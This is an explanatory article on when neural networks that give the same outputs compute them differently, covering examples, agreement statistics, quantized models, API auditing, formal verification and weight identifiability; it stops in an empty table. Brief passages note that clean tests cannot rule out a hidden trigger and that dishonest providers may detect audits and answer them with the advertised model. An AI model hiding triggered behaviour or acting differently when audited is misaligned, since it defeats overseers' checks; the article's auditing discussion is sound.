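# Behavioural and mechanistic equivalence of neural networks: same outputs, different internal computation

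## What does it mean for two networks to be equivalent?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and usually a great many settings fit about equally well. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every input anyone has tried but compute it differently. They are then behaviourally equivalent on those inputs but not mechanistically equivalent, which would require them to reach their outputs by the same internal computation.

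Whether two networks share a mechanism matters whenever someone wants to apply a conclusion about one network to another, or to extend a conclusion from tested inputs to untested ones. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI auditors, who have to find out whether a hidden mechanism lies behind benign behaviour. Outputs alone are weak evidence of whether such a mechanism exists.

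### Functions and steps

In mathematics, a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so "double the number" and "add the number to itself" are different instructions for computing the same function. A network is a function in this sense, and it is also one particular way of computing that function.

The computation runs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias, usually counted as one of the weights), and applies a simple rule to the total. The examples below use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The unit's output is called its activation. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and a layer's activations for an input are its representation of that input.

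Most current language models are transformers. Besides ordinary layers, a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in a sequence. For example, an attention head can move information from a name early in a sentence to the position where the model must produce that name again.

Training starts from random weights. It runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, but often with nearly the same score.

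### Two networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with two hidden units can compute it in more than one way.

Network A: h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2.

Network B: g1 = ReLU(a − b), g2 = ReLU(b − a), y = g1 + g2.

| Input (a, b) | h1 | h2 | Output of A | g1 | g2 | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
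| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both networks compute exclusive-or correctly on all four binary inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), A gives 1 and B gives 0, but neither is wrong because exclusive-or is not defined there.

If the inputs a and b can take any values from 0 to 1, the possible inputs fill a square with the four binary cases at its corners. B outputs the distance between the inputs, |a − b|. Where the sum of the inputs is at most 1, A outputs a + b, which equals |a − b| exactly when one of the inputs is 0. Where the sum is at least 1, A outputs 2 − a − b, which equals |a − b| exactly when one of the inputs is 1. The two networks therefore agree everywhere on the edges of the square but differ everywhere inside it.

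### Equivalence in behaviour

If two networks compute the functions f and g, their behavioural equivalence can have one of three strengths, depending on the inputs for which f and g give the same outputs.

- On a finite set S: f(x) = g(x) for every x in S.
- On a distribution D, meaning a source that yields some inputs more often than others: the probability that f(x) ≠ g(x), for an x drawn from D, is zero.
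- On all inputs: f(x) = g(x) for every x that the networks can accept.

The disagreement rate is the probability that two networks give different outputs on an input drawn from the distribution. In practice, people accept a low rate instead of zero, and they have to estimate it from a sample. Networks that agree on all inputs also agree on every set and every distribution, but agreement on a set implies nothing by itself about inputs outside it.

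A and B are equivalent on the four binary inputs, and therefore on any distribution that yields only those four, whatever the proportions. On the uniform distribution over the whole square, their disagreement rate is 1, because they agree only on the edges, which have no area. Their disagreement rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the input distribution.

The disagreement rate also depends on what counts as an answer. Suppose a user rounds the outputs, reading anything above 0.5 as yes and the rest as no. A then gives yes wherever the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which is three quarters of the square. B gives yes wherever the inputs differ by more than 0.5, which is one quarter of the square, all of it inside A's region. Rounding therefore lowers the disagreement rate from 1 to one half without changing either network.

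### Equivalence in mechanism

"The same internal computation" is vaguer than "the same output" because a computation can be described at several levels of detail. Four levels recur in research on neural networks: weights, representations, circuits and algorithms.

Sameness of weights is the strictest. It requires the same numbers in the same places, and if the two networks also share their layout, everything else about their computation matches as well. It is too strict for most purposes. Swap h1 and h2 in network A, carrying their weights along, and the arithmetic is what it was before, though a list of the weights now reads differently. (Reordering units is one example of a weight symmetry, a change to the weights that leaves the output unchanged on every input.)

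Comparing networks' representations means comparing the activations that each input produces, regardless of the weights. This requires deciding which differences between activations to ignore. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use a linear measure of how closely a linear transformation of one network's representations can match the other's. No transformation, linear or not, can turn the hidden activations of either A or B into those of the other. A's hidden layer gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activations, while B's gives them different ones, so no function of A's activations can reproduce B's. The reverse is also impossible, because B's hidden layer gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activations, while A's gives them different ones.

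A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. Two networks share a circuit if their components can be matched so that each pair plays the same role. One way to find a unit's role is to set it to zero and see which outputs change. In A, zeroing h2 changes the output only on the binary input (1, 1), from 0 to 2, while zeroing h1 changes it on three of the four inputs. In B, zeroing g1 changes the output only on (1, 0), and zeroing g2 only on (0, 1). Since no unit in A affects the same inputs as a unit in B, no unit in either network has a counterpart in the other.

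Two networks are equivalent at the level of the algorithm if they compute the same quantities in the same order, regardless of which components compute them. A adds the inputs and subtracts twice any amount by which the sum exceeds 1. B subtracts each input from the other and keeps the positive result. Most people would call these different algorithms.

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how finely the algorithm is described. Sun and Toneva devised six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, and hard-coded each as a transformer. Four of the procedures sort the list and check the result against the expected order, while the other two use counting to detect duplicates. From each transformer they generated 100 variants that share an algorithm by construction but differ in layout and weights. All 600 models have an accuracy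 of at least 96 per cent. The four sorting procedures count as one algorithm if the description is "sort, then check", but as four if it goes step by step.

Facts about the networks do not determine which description to use. Sun and Toneva therefore call what they compare an "interpretation" rather than an "algorithm", meaning a procedure at a chosen level of abstraction. They report that defining an algorithm without choosing a level leads to pathological definitions of equivalence. The level matters because a description that mentions only the input and output makes all behaviourally equivalent networks mechanistically equivalent too, while one that mentions every weight separates networks that differ only in the order of their units.

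A claim that two networks are the same is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the level of description. For example, networks A and B above give the same outputs on the four binary inputs, but they use different algorithms at the level of single additions and subtractions. Both claims can be true because one is about the networks' outputs and the other is about how they compute them.

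### Where the distinction comes from

Cognitive scientists and philosophers worked out these distinctions to compare people with computer programs. They asked whether a program that solves a problem as well as a person does also explains how the person solves it.

David Marr, who studied vision, separated three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and what physical machinery it runs on. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, discusses similar schemes by Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson alongside Marr's. Two networks are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. This mapping from inputs to outputs belongs to Marr's top level, usually called the computational level, a name that misleads newcomers because the procedure belongs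 one level down. Weights fit the scheme less neatly because they resemble machinery, as the strengths of connections between neurons do, but the same weights can run on quite different chips.

Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, explains why matching a person's behaviour is not enough to explain how the person thinks. Computers get sums right, but they work in binary, with operations that nobody learns at school, so they are useless as a model of how a person does sums. He also imagines a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A single pulse nearly always follows a double pulse, except after one special pattern, when the order reverses. A simulation could reproduce this regularity perfectly, but according to Pylyshyn an observer can learn almost nothing from it about how the box works. The box is transmitting English in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule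 "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted German instead, the pattern would disappear with no change to the wiring. The observer sampled only one input distribution and mistook a property of the inputs for a property of the mechanism.

In that literature, the two kinds of sameness are called weak and strong equivalence. Buller defines them in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, citing Pylyshyn's 1984 book for the distinction. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they produce the same output from the same input. For strong equivalence, each intermediate state of one procedure must also have exactly one corresponding state in the other, and whenever the first procedure would take the system from one state to the next, the second must take it between the corresponding states. A and B are not strongly equivalent even on the binary inputs, because the hidden state (1,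 0) in A arises from two inputs and would need two corresponding states in B.

Buller takes an example from Owen Flanagan. A computer gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. One hypothesis is that it computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. Another is that it computes the same product and then adds 2n − n. If only the first five inputs had been tested, a third hypothesis, that the computer repeats its input, would also fit, because the product is zero for each of them. The first two hypotheses agree for every number, so further testing cannot decide between them. Flanagan's intuition was that both should count as good explanations because they are functionally equivalent. Buller objects that they are incompatible claims about the states the computer passes through, and at most one is true. Buller has the stronger argument. The difference in steps may be too trivial to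 care about, but that is a reason to choose a coarser description, in which the two procedures count as one. The question of which steps the computer takes still has a definite answer.

The example also shows that a difference in mechanism need not show up in behaviour, however many inputs one tries, though A and B may have suggested otherwise. He and colleagues give a less contrived pair. One is a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back into the units over time, and the other is a chain in which signals travel one way only. For every input, the two produce each output with the same probability at the delay after which they respond, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole rather than as separable parts, and the chain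 has zero.

The most famous pair of this sort comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an imaginary machine that stores a list of every conversation two people could type in an hour in which at least one side's contributions make sense. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues this way for the hour. Its replies are sensible whatever the interrogator says, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the people who compiled the list did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

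Block claims only that at least one kind of processing disqualifies a system from being intelligent, which leaves room for many kinds that qualify. If Martians turned out to behave like people but process information differently, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, rejects even his limited claim and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. The dispute is about intelligence, and both sides agree that a lookup table and a thinking person work differently inside.

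An obvious objection is that the machine could not exist. Block puts the number of conversations at around 10^1500, more than there are particles in the universe, and answers that a merely possible machine is enough to refute a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. This answer is less convincing for a question about real networks. A network has a limited number of weights, so if it gives correct answers on far more inputs than those weights could store, it cannot be a pure lookup table. Behaviour and a limit on size can therefore rule out some mechanisms, but they do not identify a single one, as A and B show with two hidden units each.

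Functionalists hold that mental states can be defined by their causal roles and not by what they consist of, but they need not treat two systems as equivalent just because their inputs and outputs match. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, describes an organism by a machine table, which gives the probability of each next state and each motor output for every combination of an internal state and a set of sensory inputs. He calls this table the system's functional organization. Two systems that share it may be made of different materials, but they behave alike and pass through corresponding internal states, which is close to strong equivalence. A functionalist of Putnam's kind can therefore agree that Block's machine does not think, because its table is nothing like a person's.

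Block attributes to Michael Dummett a different position, which does make behaviour sufficient. On this view, a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim to implicit knowledge of a language as a human being, however different its internal mechanisms. Some defenders of functionalism have relied on the same idea, and Block meant his machine to counter that defence.

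Putnam's account also leaves the choice of level open. He notes that one physical system can realise many machine tables at once, so it has a functional organization only relative to a description. Still, he calls it a truism that similar behaviour in two systems is at least a reason to suspect similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. The strength of the first reason depends on how many different organizations could have produced the behaviour, and at least two can compute exclusive-or on four inputs.

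## What does agreement on a test set establish?

People usually compare models by accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model answers correctly. Two models with the same accuracy can give different answers. Suppose each is right on 95 per cent of the inputs. Their disagreement rate can be anywhere from zero, if they give the same wrong answers on the same inputs, to 10 per cent, if they never fail on the same input. It cannot be higher, because the models are both right on at least 90 per cent of the inputs.

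If two models each score 95 per cent on a test with two possible answers per question, and their errors are independent, the probability that exactly one model is right is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, so they disagree on 9.5 per cent of the inputs. Two models with identical scores may therefore agree no more often than expected by chance, given their accuracy.

### Measures of agreement

Error consistency, a use of the statistic known as Cohen's kappa, compares the overlap between two models' errors with the overlap that independent errors would give:

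κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

c is the share of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, and e is the expected share if their errors are independent. For models with accuracies p and q, e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.905 when both models are 95 per cent accurate.

| Errors of two models at 95% accuracy | Both right | One right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same inputs | 95% | 0% | 5% | 1 |
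| Independent | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| Never on the same input | 90% | 10% | 0% | −0.05 |

Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right. If two models get the same questions wrong but give different wrong answers, κ is still 1. It is undefined for two models that are always right, such as A and B on the four binary inputs, because e is then 1.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses κ to compare people with image classifiers, and treats a positive value as a sign of similar processing strategies and zero as a sign of independent ones. When people and networks classified 160 images resembling line drawings, the networks that scored better on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were no more consistent with people in their errors. But similar errors are weak evidence of similar strategies. If some images are blurred or mislabelled, two models with nothing in common internally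 will both fail on them.

Many models produce a probability for each possible answer, which allows a finer comparison. If one model gives answer v the probability p(v) and the other gives it q(v), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all answers of p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A simpler measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences |p(v) − q(v)|.

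Measures such as KL divergence can rank pairs of models in the opposite order from the disagreement rate. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9, both answer yes, but the divergence is 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the answers differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008.

### Compressed language models

The most thorough evidence that matching scores hide changed answers comes from compressed language models. Developers often quantize a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run, and they usually justify this by showing that accuracy has hardly changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with the 16-bit originals question by question and counted a "flip" whenever an answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

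| Model and method | Test | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b chat, 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | PIQA | 77.2% | 0.00 | 6.09% |
| Llama2-13b chat, 4-bit (AWQ) | ARC Challenge | 50.2% | 0.00 | 6.31% |
| Yi-6b chat, 8-bit (bitsandbytes) | MMLU | 63.0% | 0.00 | 3.62% |
| Llama2-70b chat, 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | MMLU | 63.2% | −0.78 | 5.65% |
| Llama2-70b chat, 8-bit weights (GPTQ) | MMLU | 63.2% | −0.01 | 0.26% |

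Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, so they understate the disagreement rate on questions with more than two options. For the 4-bit Llama2-70b model on MMLU, a test of four-option exam questions, counting these changes raises the share of changed answers from 5.65 to 8.08 per cent.

Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because a random change has more ways to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's top two options. On MMLU, the original Llama2-70b model has an average gap of 0.76 when it is right and 0.43 when it is wrong. Compression changes all the probabilities slightly, so the top two options are more likely to swap when their probabilities are close. It changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones, and enough of the wrong answers became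 right to make up most of the loss.

Whether flips matter depends on the use. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten, the same 4-bit model scored 7.02 against the original's 7.43. However, the 4-bit Llama2-13b model scored higher than its original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. They present flips as a warning that a model's behaviour has changed, whether or not its performance has worsened.

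Later studies find the same pattern. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work by Rababah and colleagues, who compressed models to between 8 and 2 bits and found that behaviour diverged at moderate compression even when accuracy appeared unchanged. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that answers flip more often where the model was uncertain, and that the flips tend towards biased answers for some social groups and away from them for others. An average over the whole test can hide both effects.

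A model's scores for the possible answers may change even when its answer stays the same. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested a model that answers questions about pictures. Quantizing it to 4 bits changed 265 of 9,000 answers and barely affected accuracy, but it could shift the scores for "yes" and "no" towards those the model produces when an average input replaces the picture.

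Reports on compressed models often give KL divergence instead of the number of changed answers. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined how to convert one into the other, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio recorded how often the two ranked a different token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. This rate was close to the total variation between them, with a median ratio of 1.05, but it roughly followed the square root of KL divergence. This is because a small disturbance that shifts a model's scores by ε changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, but increases KL divergence in proportion to ε².

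The conversion factor for KL also varied fourfold across models and texts. When two compression methods were tested on different models and texts, and their rates of changed tokens differed by at least a tenth, ranking them by KL divergence gave the wrong order in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for total variation. KL divergence is therefore a poor guide to how many answers changed unless the methods are compared on the same model and the same kind of text.

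### What a clean test shows

Suppose a test on n independent inputs finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^n. This probability is 0.05 when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the rate were higher, the test would find no disagreement less than 5 per cent of the time, so statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 3/n.

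A test on 3,000 inputs without a disagreement therefore puts the disagreement rate at no more than 0.1 per cent. At that limit, the two networks could still disagree on a thousand queries a day in a service that handles a million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require three million inputs without a disagreement.

The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, so a thousand rewordings of one question do not count as a thousand independent inputs. The result also applies only to the distribution from which the inputs were drawn. A and B would pass any test drawn from the four binary inputs, but the training data may not determine what either model does on other inputs.

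Even within the tested distribution, the bound limits how often the models disagree, but not how they behave when they do. If a certain kind of input occurs once in a million, a test of 3,000 inputs has a 99.7 per cent chance of containing none. The two models could behave in any way on such inputs, so a test that finds no disagreement cannot rule out a hidden trigger.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

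A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt differently twice. Comparing two such models therefore requires testing whether their answers come from the same distribution. This matters to customers, who often use a model through a company's API and cannot see whether the company has quantized or replaced it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for this situation. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. If both sources have the same distribution of answers, answers from different sources should match at about as many positions as answers from the same source. The test measures how far the matches between sources fall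 short of the matches within each source, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a shortfall at least as large.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to make its text recognisable.) Detection was much weaker when the only change was storing the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. When a model had a single pass of extra training on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

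Gao and colleagues then audited 31 combinations of provider and Llama model in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. The result could depend on the prompts. For example, Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming tasks and general instructions.

Passing this test is weak evidence that two models are the same. At a detection rate of 77.4 per cent, more than a fifth of altered models pass, and the test cannot detect some differences at any sample size. For example, suppose one model writes "aa" or "bb" with equal probability and another writes "ab" or "ba" with equal probability. Both produce "a" half the time at each position, so two outputs match at the same average number of positions whether they come from the same model or from different ones, even though the two models never write the same string.

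*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much lower detection rates. With quantized versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20 per cent and was usually near 5 per cent, no better than its false-alarm rate. Running the same model on different software could also produce large distances, so a failed test does not prove that anyone altered the weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers dishonest providers, which are harder still to detect because they may send only some queries to a cheaper model, or recognise an audit and answer it with the advertised model. Auditors then need prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

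Access to token probabilities makes a test far more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested one token at a time and compared the average log probability of each candidate token. They could detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. If such a test finds no difference, that result still applies only to the prompts used.

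### Checking every input in a region

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a region, such as the whole square on which A and B are defined, not just for the sampled ones. One such property is ε-equivalence, which means that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than a tolerance ε. Another is Top-1 equivalence, which means that the networks always rank the same answer highest. Neither property guarantees the other in general. For example, two networks whose outputs differ by at most 0.01 may choose different answers when the leading options are nearly tied.

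A verifier typically starts from the range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take. On the whole square, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, so A's output lies between −2 and 2. The same method puts B's output between 0 and 2. The difference A − B must then lie between −4 and 2, a range too wide to show whether A and B always agree within a tolerance of 0.1. The verifier can then try a point in the square. At (0.5, 0.5) the difference is 1, which disproves equivalence.

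The same arithmetic proves agreement within the tolerance on the small square where both inputs are at most 0.01. There, h2 is always zero and both outputs lie between 0 and 0.02, so the networks cannot differ by more than 0.02. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without testing any of them. When a verifier can neither prove agreement nor find a counterexample, it splits the region into smaller pieces and repeats the process on each.

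Calculating the two networks' output ranges separately loses information. If two identical networks each have outputs between 0 and 1, separate ranges allow a difference anywhere from −1 to 1, although the real difference is always zero. Differential verification tracks the difference directly, layer by layer. Before each ReLU, the new difference is the previous layer's difference multiplied by one network's weights, plus the difference between the networks' weights multiplied by the other network's activations, plus any difference between their biases. For identical networks, every term is zero. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that this method proved two identical networks equivalent in one pass, whereas all other existing tools failed. The method suits a compressed or lightly retrained copy but helps less with independently trained networks, whose weights may differ greatly even if they compute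 the same function.

The difficulty of deciding exact equivalence depends on the networks' depth. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the time needed to decide it grows only polynomially with the networks' size. Each hidden unit bends the output along one flat boundary, so an algorithm can subtract one network from the other and check whether the bends along each boundary cancel. A's output bends along the lines a + b = 0 and a + b = 1, while B's bends along a = b. None of these bends cancel, so A and B cannot compute the same function on all inputs.

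Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is coNP-complete when they have two or more hidden layers. One input on which they disagree refutes equivalence, but no one knows an efficient method that always confirms it, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) showed that proving ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. Teuber, Kern and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024).

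The proof by Stargalla and colleagues shows that two networks can differ only in regions too small for random testing to find. It turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a network that outputs zero everywhere except in a tiny box around each assignment that makes the formula true. If no such assignment exists, the network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero. Otherwise it is not, so deciding equivalence would also decide whether the formula can be made true. With 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, a random point in the unit cube falls inside the box with a probability below 10^−200, so no feasible amount of random testing would find it. These are worst cases, and equivalence may be easier to check for real networks.

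In practice, verification works for feed-forward ReLU networks far smaller than current language models. Transformers don't have the piecewise linear form that these tools assume, because attention multiplies activations together. Teuber and colleagues tested their tool on several networks, including pruned ones (with some weights removed) that classify jets of particles at CERN. On the pruned networks, its median speed was more than 300 times that of a leading general-purpose verifier.

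They consider Top-1 equivalence over a large region usually impossible to prove, because pruning nearly always changes some answers. Their alternative requires the new network to match the original only where the original's confidence exceeds a threshold. The tool certified 327 per cent more benchmark cases for this weaker property than the general-purpose verifier did, but the guarantee does not cover inputs where the original's confidence falls below the threshold.

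### When finite testing can settle equivalence

Edward F. Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* examines what experiments on a sealed machine can reveal. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states and can restart each machine from its initial state, a finite test can determine whether two machines are behaviourally equivalent on all input sequences.

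To see why, suppose two machines have n states each, and we group all 2n states by output. In each round, we separate any members of a group that the same input sends to different groups. Every round adds at least one group until no more splits are possible. We start with at least two groups, unless every output is the same and the machines are trivially equivalent, and we can have at most 2n. The splitting therefore stops within 2n − 2 rounds, and states still in the same group give the same outputs on every input sequence. So if the machines disagree on any sequence, they disagree on one of at most 2n − 2 inputs in length.

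Such a test soon becomes impractical. With two possible inputs at each step and 10 states per machine, there are 2^18, or 262,144, sequences of the full length. With 100 states there are about 4 × 10^59.

Without a limit on the number of states, no finite test can establish that two machines are equivalent. One machine could count its inputs, match the other's outputs until the test is over and then give different ones. Moore proved that for any machine and any experiment on it, some other machine would have produced the same results, although a further experiment could tell the two apart.

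A neural network on a digital computer accepts a finite number of distinct inputs if their length is limited, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice, Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10^1277 different prompts of 250 tokens, which is far too many to test.

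## When do different weights compute exactly the same function?

A weight symmetry never changes a network's output, so two networks that differ only by such a symmetry are behaviourally equivalent on all inputs. A line of algebra proves this, without any need to test the networks.

### Reordering, scaling and changes of basis

Reordering hidden units, the simplest symmetry, already gives many equivalent weight settings. A layer of 64 units has 64! orderings, about 10^89, and a second layer of the same size raises the total to about 10^178.

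ReLU allows a continuous symmetry as well. For any positive c, ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and its outgoing weights by 1/c changes nothing downstream. Network A had h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. Swapping its units and scaling h2 by 3 and h1 by 2 gives:

k1 = ReLU(3a + 3b − 3), k2 = ReLU(2a + 2b), y = −(2/3)·k1 + (1/2)·k2.

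The factor must be positive because ReLU(−x) is not −ReLU(x). Many older networks use tanh, an S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights can all change sign together, but no other scaling works. A layer of 64 tanh units therefore has 2^64 × 64! equivalent weight settings, about 10^108.

Attention has a larger family of symmetries. To calculate how much information to move from one position to another, an attention head multiplies the representation at the receiving position by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and the one at the sending position by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with M·W_Q and W_K with the transposed inverse of M times W_K leaves every score unchanged. For example, the query (1, 2) and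 the key (3, 1) have a score of 3 + 2 = 5. One choice of M turns them into (3, 2) and (3, −2), which have a score of 9 − 4 = 5.

This is a change of basis, which expresses the same information in different coordinates. The value and output matrices, which determine what a head moves, allow it too, because only their product affects the result. Many current language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so fewer choices of M for W_Q and W_K leave the output unchanged. Mixing the units of a ReLU layer in this way would generally change the output, because ReLU acts on each unit separately.

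### Recovering weights from outputs

The converse, that two networks computing the same function must be related by a weight symmetry, is harder to prove. Mathematicians call the weights identifiable when the function determines them up to reordering and scaling (or sign changes, for tanh).

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that the function a tanh network computes determines its weights, up to the order and signs of the hidden units, if no hidden unit is redundant. His theorem applies only to networks with a single hidden layer, as *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* points out. Fefferman and Markel extended the result to deeper networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* (1994), and under their conditions the function also determines the number of layers and units. They assume that every bias and weight is non-zero, that no two biases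 in a layer have the same absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Such conditions exclude cases like two units with identical incoming weights, where only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Weights chosen at random satisfy the conditions with probability 1.

The places where a ReLU network's output bends give evidence about its weights. The position of a first-layer unit's flat boundary, such as the line a + b = 1 for h2, gives the unit's incoming weights up to a common factor. A second-layer unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer unit's boundary, because the first-layer unit's contribution starts or stops there. The sharpness of the bend gives the weight between the two units.

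Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this into a procedure that needs only a network's outputs. It queries points along a line to locate where the slope changes. It then queries points near each change to fit a flat boundary, and points far away to check whether that boundary continues straight, which would mean the unit that produces it is in the first layer. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

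Their theorem also recovers the layout and all the hidden weights and biases, up to order and scale. It assumes a fully connected network in which every unit's boundary shows up as a bend in the output, and the boundaries of any two connected units cross. It also assumes one can query any input, which an ordinary test set does not allow. For example, y = ReLU(a + b + 1) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) − 1 equals A's output everywhere on the square from 0 to 1, but at (−1, −1) it gives −1 where A gives 0. No reordering or scaling connects the two sets of weights, because the networks differ in a bend that lies outside the square.

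Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, require the two networks to agree only on a bounded open region. They consider networks with one output, whose other layers have at least two units each and never get wider from input to output. For every such layout, they construct one network whose weights are identifiable among non-degenerate networks with the same layout. This proves that the layout has no further symmetry that works for every choice of weights, but not that a particular trained network is identifiable.

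Grillo and Montúfar (2026) extended earlier results to more layouts in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. They proved that whenever the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two, some weights are identifiable and remain so after any sufficiently small change. The "most" in the title refers to layouts, and a layout with identifiable weights can also have weights that are not identifiable. Removing redundant units does not always fix this, because the paper also constructs networks from which no unit can be removed but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function.

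### Hidden symmetries

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four ways, besides reordering and scaling neurons, to change the weights of some networks without changing the function they compute.

- A unit is never active. A second-layer unit with only negative weights and a negative bias is an example, since the activations it receives are never negative. Small changes to its weights have no effect.
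- Two units in consecutive layers are never active on the same input, so the weight between them can change freely.
- A later ReLU outputs zero over a whole region and erases what earlier layers computed there.
- A layer's activations all lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane in three dimensions. A unit in the next layer can then tilt its boundary around that plane without changing its output.

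Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common such freedom is by drawing 5,000 random settings of the weights for each of several layouts. For each network, they counted the independent ways small changes to the weights could alter the function, and compared the count with the maximum that scaling allows. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum.

| Inputs and units per hidden layer | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
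|---|---|---|
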